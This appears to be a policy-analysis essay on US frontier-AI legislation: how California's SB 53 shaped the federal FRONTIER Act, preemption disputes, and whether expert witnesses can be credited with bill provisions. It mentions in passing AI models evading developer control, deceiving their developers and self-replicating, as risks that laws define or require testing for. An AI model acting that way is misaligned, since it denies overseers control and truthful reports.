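The evidence suggests that SB 53 drew on the California report. The legislature wrote in the law that the report and "testimony from legislative hearings" before the state legislature showed the advances in AI that the act addresses. Wiener's office told colleagues that the bill drew on the report's recommendations. According to a CalMatters transcript, he began his presentation of the bill to an Assembly committee with SB 1047 and Newsom's veto.

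Supporters of SB 53 matched four of its parts to passages in the report: published safety protocols, reports on pre-release tests, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. None of these was among the main requests that Russell and Bengio made to the Senate in 2023. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, therefore has the best claim of the professors to have shaped SB 53.

Bengio may have influenced SB 53 indirectly. Its findings divide catastrophic risks into "malicious uses and malfunctions", which are two of the three categories in the international scientific report he chaired. Russell's research centre at Berkeley supported SB 53, as did the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the source of his shutdown rule, although the law did not include that rule or any other shutdown rule.

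### The definition that reached Congress

Borrowing in the other direction is much easier to show. The table compares SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk with the one in the FRONTIER Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives published ten months later.

| Part of the definition | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | "foreseeable and material" | The same words |
| What the developer does | "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model | The same words |
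| Link to the harm | The model will "materially contribute" | The same words |
| Harm to people | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 | The same |
| Harm to property | More than $1 billion | The same, but a fall in share value does not count |
| Number of events | "a single incident" | The same words |
| Help with weapons | "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Assistance "not publicly available" with the same weapons or a cyber weapon |
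| Unsupervised conduct | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft | The same list |
| Loss of control | Evading the control of the developer or user | The same |
| Exceptions | Public information, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute | The same three |

Two drafters could independently choose a $1 billion limit, but not this whole sequence of words. The change to the weapons clause matters most. A model that gave a beginner simple but unpublished instructions might not offer "expert-level" help, so the federal wording could cover cases that California's does not.

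The sponsors acknowledged drawing on state laws. The Great American AI Act was the June discussion draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives its aim as raising "leading state-level" laws to national standards.

The text moved closer to the state laws between June and July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft did not limit catastrophic risk to a single incident, did not treat a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident, and allowed 15 days for reports. It also lacked the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require. The FRONTIER Act includes the three missing provisions and adopts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

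The sponsors moved away from California's approach in one respect. The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the July bill did not, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

The FRONTIER Act also drops SB 53's requirement that a loss of control injure someone before a developer has to report it, which makes the federal bill stronger on this point than the law it copies.

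### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt with a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further, or with a ceiling, which forbids them from going further.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, whether the laws concerned catastrophic risk or hiring software. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, and he and Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed on a five-year version with exceptions. Blackburn then withdrew her support and proposed deleting the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against.

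The 99 senators who voted against including that moratorium in that bill did not necessarily want states to regulate frontier models, because many objected to losing laws on child safety or the use of performers' voices. Republican leaders made another attempt at preemption that autumn, but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption statute. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

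The administration could discourage new laws in other ways. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill failed in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator and will join the state Senate.

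The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 paired federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* noted that the text did not distinguish between federalizing state laws and preempting them. The draft would also have displaced a California law that has little to do with catastrophic risk and requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

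The draft's line between regulating AI's use and regulating its development is hard to apply. A law on what chatbots may tell children concerns use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, so a court would have to decide whether the law regulated development. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

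The FRONTIER Act replaced the general ban with three specific ones. It barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The text is less clear about whether it covers them, because a state could argue that obligations already in force are not "new".

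The ban covers fewer subjects than the June draft but would last longer, since it has no expiry date. The clause also does not make the ban depend on the federal rules remaining in force. If a court struck down the disclosure duties as compelled speech, for instance, developers could argue that the states still had no power to replace them.

The FRONTIER Act would affect the 2023 proposals unevenly. Its clause on audits covers any requirement to obtain "approval" for training or releasing a model if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk, so a state probably could not license developers. But none of the three subjects clearly includes an off switch, so California could apparently revive the shutdown duty from SB 1047 even after the Act had displaced most of SB 53.

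In November 2026 Trahan proposed a revision that would let states keep laws stronger than the federal one, making the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum. Someone would still have to compare the laws clause by clause to decide which is stronger. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the bill's 72 hours, but California protects whistleblowers and the bill does not. By contrast, the bill that Cruz was negotiating in the Senate would override state AI laws.

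### One national rule or several

One argument for a single national rule is that a company cannot sensibly train a different frontier model for each state, the way it can sell different insurance policies in Ohio and Texas. The strictest large state therefore tends to set the rule for everyone, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar objection to SB 1047, arguing that AI safety was a matter for the federal government (CalChamber, 2024).

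So far the state laws differ little. A developer that discovered a critical safety incident would have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, so reporting to all three within 72 hours would meet every deadline. Differences in strictness create paperwork, but a company can usually comply with all of the laws by following the strictest rule. The argument for preemption would be much stronger if one state required what another forbade, for example if one made developers publish test results that another made them keep secret for security reasons.

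SB 53 already offers a way to reduce duplicate reporting. California's emergency services office can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with California's. If Congress enacted the 72-hour deadline, California could accept it even if Congress did not preempt state law. The arrangement applies only to incident reports, but Congress or the states could extend it to safety frameworks and audits.

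Supporters of state laws often describe the states as laboratories, where a mistake affects one state and a success can spread. For frontier AI, states can find out whether a rule is workable. By 2029, Illinois should know whether enough qualified auditors exist and whether developers give them adequate access, two of the main uncertainties about the FRONTIER Act's plan for licensed auditors. But nobody can measure whether California's rules prevent more catastrophes than Florida's, because people in both states use the same models and a catastrophe might cross state lines.

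States have also been quicker to correct their laws. California left out audits in 2025 and Illinois added them less than a year later, while Congress had still not enacted a safety rule for frontier models. A federal ceiling would prevent states from going further than Congress had, and a later Congress would need 60 votes in the Senate to raise it. The risk is smaller if the ceiling expires, as in the June draft, or if the federal regulator can strengthen the rules without a new statute. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary some of this power, including through an annual review of the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

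## Can a bill provision be credited to a witness?

The FRONTIER Act's borrowing from California is easy to prove because a long run of words appears in both texts. Testimony rarely provides such evidence. The usual argument for a witness's influence is that a senator heard a professor propose a measure and later sponsored something like it, but the senator might have sponsored the same measure without the testimony.

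### What else has to be true

The argument works only if four more conditions hold:

- The senator was not already planning the measure.
- No common source explains both the testimony and the bill. A witness and a senator's staff may have read the same article, or talked to the same company.
- The match is specific. Many people can think of a licence independently, but few would think of the same unusual exemption.
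- Some record links the two, such as a dated draft, an email or a statement by the sponsor.

A little arithmetic shows why the third condition matters so much. A match multiplies the odds that a witness had influence by this ratio:

probability of a match with influence ÷ probability of a match without it

In an invented example, the chance that a witness influenced a bill looks like 20 per cent before anyone compares the texts, and a bill the witness influenced would certainly contain the measure. If four out of five bills on the subject would contain it anyway, the ratio is 1.25 and the chance rises only to 24 per cent. If only one bill in 50 would contain it anyway, the ratio is 50 and the chance rises to 93 per cent. Real measures also differ in how often bills would contain them without the witness's influence.

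A claim of influence can then receive one of three grades:

- Documented: a sponsor, a staff member or a draft connects the provision to the witness.
- Plausible: the sponsor heard the proposal and changed position afterwards, but no record gives the reason.
- Unsupported: the only evidence is a general resemblance and the order of events.

### Members choose who informs them

A senator may agree with a witness because the senator chose someone who already shared that view. In *How Are Politicians Informed*, the political scientists Ban, Park and You explain that a committee's chair has the final say over invitations, although the minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day. They collected records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Federal officials made up about 25 per cent of the witnesses, and people from universities and think tanks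 about 8 per cent.

Committees invited universities and think tanks at higher rates when a hearing had no bill attached. When there was a bill, they turned more to trade associations, labour unions and membership groups, whose testimony helps show who will support it. Ban and colleagues infer that chairs are more willing to learn before they have committed themselves to a text. This makes it slightly more plausible that Russell and Bengio influenced Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which was published after they testified.

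Ban, Park and You (2025), in *How Congress Gathers Information*, stress that members' partisan incentives affect what Congress hears. Even a committee chair who wants to learn chooses the witnesses. All three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing had publicly warned of extinction from AI, so a senator who left worried about AI had not heard the opposing view there.

Professors also tend to testify when an issue is new to Congress. In *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye compared summaries of congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021 with summaries of all earlier hearings on the same topic. Academics made up a larger share of the witnesses when the language was new. As an issue became familiar, their share fell and the shares of think tanks and government agencies rose. Dye suggests that universities reward original research whether or not politicians want it yet, so professors already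 know about a problem when Congress first notices it.

It is easy to give professors too much credit if they testify before most of the bills exist, because almost any later bill will come after some professor's proposal. Testifying first shows only that a professor could have influenced the bill.

Sometimes a senator raises an idea and the witnesses agree with it. In July 2023 Blumenthal described how aviation regulators collect reports of accidents and asked whether AI companies should have a similar duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript records the witnesses nodding and Bengio answering "Absolutely". Two months later, incident reporting was in the framework. A search of the transcript for witnesses who supported it would find all three, even though Blumenthal had raised it.

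Blumenthal also had the idea of allowing private lawsuits before he raised it with the witnesses. He told them that he and Hawley had discussed putting a right to sue into legislation, said he hoped for their support, and noted "nodding heads, for the record". Their approval may have helped him defend the idea.

### Tracing ideas through the text

Researchers have tried to measure outside influence on Congress across many laws, with mixed results. *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014), a chapter by the sociologist Paul Burstein, reports that advocacy visible in the press had "virtually no impact on policy change". Burstein suggests that advocacy closer to the drafting may matter more, especially when legislators ask for it. Testimony is advocacy of that kind, so the finding about advocacy in the press does not settle whether testimony works.

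*Using Ideas As My Maps*, Lerner's 2017 doctoral dissertation at Duke University, comes closest to testing whether testimony reached the text of a bill. Lerner used plagiarism-detection software to compare about 12,000 hearing speeches with five versions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that rewrote financial regulation after the banking crisis. The software flagged any shared run of at least five consecutive words, and Lerner removed false matches, such as agency names and stock phrases, by hand.

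The odds that a speech shared any text with the bill were about 1.67 times as high for academics as for otherwise similar speakers (a coefficient of 0.513). The advantage was statistically significant in three of Lerner's four models, though only weakly in one of those three. Speeches on complex subjects also matched more often. Lerner suggests that members of Congress rely on experts when a subject is beyond their own knowledge, and trust academics more because they have less at stake.

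The result supports the idea that professors can affect a bill, but shared words do not show who used them first. The hearings took place while drafts were circulating, so a witness might have been quoting the bill. Lerner also acknowledges that the method cannot find where an idea began.

Members of Congress gave more than a third of the speeches, which further complicates attribution. Lerner's main example of a match is a proposal for three-digit credit ratings, in which each digit would show the risk of default under a different level of economic stress. The speaker was Bill Foster, a physicist and congressman. The example therefore seems to show a legislator getting his own idea into a bill, and it shouldn't be counted as an outside expert's influence.

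Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, compared every bill of the 2009–2010 Congress with the others. They split the bills into 119,704 sections, which made about 7.2 billion possible pairs. After discarding pairs with little in common, they used a method from genetics that finds similar passages even when a few words differ. They found that the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, contained many provisions from failed bills, including some by Republicans.

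One of these provisions requires employers to give nursing mothers time and a private place to express milk. Almost the same wording appeared in a Senate bill that never left its committee, but a reader could not trace the provision to that bill's sponsor from the law's official history. As LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* points out, the bill that became the Affordable Care Act began as a few pages on mortgage help for military personnel, and it would be wrong to credit its original sponsor with health reform.

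Even a perfect match between two bills may not reveal where an idea came from. The Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy insurance had appeared in Republican bills in 1993. Wilkerson and colleagues quote Mitt Romney, who had signed a similar requirement into law in Massachusetts, as saying that he got the idea from the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, who got it from the Heritage Foundation. Heritage is a conservative think tank, so it could not sponsor a bill that would show up in such a comparison.

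### When the senators named their source

Blumenthal did credit witnesses with one AI bill. At the start of the July hearing, he recalled that panelists at the subcommittee's previous two hearings had said that Section 230 should not apply to AI. That law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. "Based on that feedback", he said, he and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act.

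This link is documented, because a sponsor stated it publicly within weeks of introducing the bill, but it still needs some caution. Hawley had already introduced a bill to narrow Section 230 in 2019, so the panelists probably did more to direct an existing campaign at AI than to start a new one. Senators also have a reason to give witnesses generous credit, since a bill looks better when experts seem to have asked for it.

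The two senators' other remarks are less specific. In September 2023 Hawley told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had "learned a lot" about what AI might do from the earlier hearings, and that he found it partly exhilarating and partly horrifying. He did not connect any part of the framework to a witness. Blumenthal said that the response to the framework had "encouraged and emboldened" him, and he named one person, Brad Smith of Microsoft.

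Blumenthal had also talked to witnesses in private. In July he mentioned a conversation with Dario Amodei about how Anthropic tested its model for biological dangers. A transcript can't show how much of a witness's influence came from such conversations, and companies with offices in Washington can arrange more of them than a professor in Berkeley or Montreal can.

### Self-replication

With Hawley and Blumenthal present, Russell asked the Senate to forbid self-replication. Two years later, the two senators introduced S. 2938, which mentions self-replication by name. This may suggest that Russell influenced the bill, but the idea also appeared elsewhere. The table lists his testimony and other uses of the idea in chronological order.

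| Date | Where it appeared | What was to happen |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI's report on GPT-4 | Outside evaluators tested for it before release |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman's Senate testimony | A model would have to pass a test for it |
| 21 July 2023 | Company commitments to the White House | Companies would give it attention in their testing |
| 25 July 2023 | Russell's Senate testimony | The developer would have to shut the system down and withdraw it |
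| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Developers would report test results on it to the government |
| 29 September 2025 | S. 2938 | The Energy Department would analyse it for Congress |

Russell was not the first to raise self-replication with the subcommittee. He was partly responding to the White House commitments, which he thought were too weak. Blumenthal used the word "self-replicating" in his opening remarks in July, when he described the image of AI that most alarmed the public. Later in the hearing, he mentioned that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested for self-replication.

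The bill's treatment of self-replication also suggests that Russell was not its source. His distinctive proposal was to make self-replication a ground for immediate shutdown and withdrawal. The U.S. Senate bill treats it as a capability to measure, as the companies and the executive order did. The bill lists it beside scheming and the automation of AI development, two subjects that had become much more prominent in AI safety research since the hearing. A drafter in 2025 could have taken an up-to-date list of dangerous capabilities from the tests that companies and evaluation groups were already running.

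Another part of S. 2938 shows that its drafters had ideas from elsewhere. It would require the Energy Department to develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", if it seemed likely to arise. None of the three witnesses suggested at the July hearing that the government should take over AI companies.

The claim that Russell put self-replication into S. 2938 is therefore unsupported. He may have helped the two senators take the danger seriously, but the company tests explain the word and its use in the bill better than his testimony does.

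The claim that Russell was the source of the off switch in Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act is also unsupported, although an off switch was one of his main demands. Russell had borrowed the idea, SB 1047 offered a more recent model, and the bill leaves out the most unusual part of his version, the duty to stop copies as well. He was also speaking to a Senate subcommittee, and both sponsors are members of the House. A single sentence from either sponsor crediting him could change this conclusion.

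### Licences

The evidence for crediting a witness is stronger for licences, but it favours the May witnesses. When Blumenthal opened the first hearing on 16 May 2023, he suggested transparency, limits on some uses of AI, and liability for companies, but he did not propose a licence. Altman recommended one later that day, and Marcus and Graham raised similar ideas.

By 25 July Blumenthal had changed his list. He said he had "come to the conclusion" that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, and that the senators were building on their previous hearing. His first proposal was "establishing a licensing regime for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development". On 12 September he used the same words to describe the framework.

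The May hearing could plausibly have caused the change. The timing fits, and Blumenthal said that the hearing had contributed to his list as a whole, but he did not say which idea came from whom. The idea of licences could as easily have come from Graham, a fellow senator on the Judiciary Committee, as from Altman or Marcus, and Blumenthal's staff may already have been considering it.

Russell and Bengio have a weaker claim to credit. Their written statements could have influenced Blumenthal's remarks, but his comment about building on the previous hearing suggests that he was drawing on the one in May. Their testimony probably only confirmed a choice he had already largely made.

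The framework's design does not support crediting the academic witnesses either. It leaves out Bengio's proposed limit on access to the most capable models. It covers general-purpose models, much like those Altman wanted to license. It also covers high-risk uses, a category already in the European Union's draft AI Act, where it included some kinds of facial recognition.

The framework took the phrase "safety brakes" from Microsoft but changed its meaning. Microsoft had used it in May for controls on AI systems that run critical infrastructure, and in July Blumenthal compared those brakes to Russell's proposed duty to shut a system down. The framework later applied the term to telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them ask for human review. Software that searched for matching words would credit Microsoft with a proposal it had not made.

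Software would also connect the July hearing to the September description of the framework, because Blumenthal used the same thirteen consecutive words about licensing in both.

### The missing records

The evidence that could settle these claims probably exists, but much of it is closed to the public. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request documents from federal agencies. Senate committees usually keep their records closed for at least 20 years, so historians may have to wait until the 2040s for the subcommittee's files. A senator's office papers belong to the senator, who decides when to open them.

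The Senate Judiciary Committee's record names the subcommittee's two chief counsels in 2023, David Stoopler for the Democrats and John Ehrett for the Republicans. Either might remember when licences entered the discussion. Interviewing them would be quicker than finding a dated draft, but a draft would be more reliable because people often remember their own part in events as larger than it was.

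| Claim | Grade | Evidence that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Panelists led to the bill on Section 230 and AI | Documented | Notes showing that the senators had no such bill in mind before the hearings |
| The May 2023 hearing led to the proposal for licences | Plausible | A draft from before 16 May without licences and one from soon after with them |
| Russell and Bengio led to the proposal for licences | Unsupported | A draft that changed after their written statements arrived |
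| Russell led to the mention of self-replication in S. 2938 | Unsupported | A staff memo that cites him, or an early draft with his ban |
| Russell led to the off switch in the AI Kill Switch Act | Unsupported | A statement by Lieu, Moran or their staff |

Researchers could also apply Lerner's method to the AI hearings and the bills that followed. They would need to include the witnesses' written statements, where Russell and Bengio gave most of their detail, and leave out the senators' own speeches. They should also add company policies and state bills to the comparison, or they might credit a witness with words that came from elsewhere.

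### Making an idea respectable

A defender of the professors could reply that bill provisions are the wrong place to look for their influence. Few senators need a scientist to write a clause, but they may need one to reassure them that a danger is real, so that they can sponsor a bill without looking foolish. A senator who says AI might escape human control has some protection from ridicule if a Turing Award winner has told a committee the same thing.

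Blumenthal seems to have used the hearings in this way. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2023 that the way to build a coalition was to give colleagues the information they needed "to understand what's at stake". In July he had said that the danger was no longer science fiction, citing the witnesses' testimony. Lerner gives a reason to think this can work, quoting the political scientist John Kingdon's finding that members of Congress defer to colleagues who have sat through the hearings on a subject.

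One rough test is whether a bill's sponsors attended the hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record lists five senators as present on 25 July 2023: Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar, Ossoff and Blackburn. Three of them later became the sponsor and first two cosponsors of S. 2938, and a fourth, Klobuchar, helped negotiate the 2026 Senate bill that would let the government block unsafe models. If three sponsors were picked at random from the 100 senators, the chance that all three would be among those five is about 1 in 16,000.

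The five senators belonged to a subcommittee on technology, and senators who already worry about AI are more likely both to attend a hearing about it and to sponsor a bill. This pattern could have appeared even if the hearing changed nobody's mind.

S. 5616 is evidence against the reply that hearing the professors in person made licences respectable. Of the bills introduced before September 2026, it came closest to a licence for AI models, yet Romney and his four cosponsors all missed the July hearing, though they may have read about it or talked to colleagues who were there.

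People other than professors can also make a proposal respectable. A company asking for regulation of its own product is more surprising than a scientist asking for it. Licensing lost that kind of support when Altman changed his position in 2025, although Russell and Bengio's case for it was as strong as before.

Events may persuade senators more than either group does. Hawley and Blumenthal had heard Russell warn about AI break-ins in 2023, but when they pressed for a vote on S. 2938 three years later, they cited attacks that had already happened.
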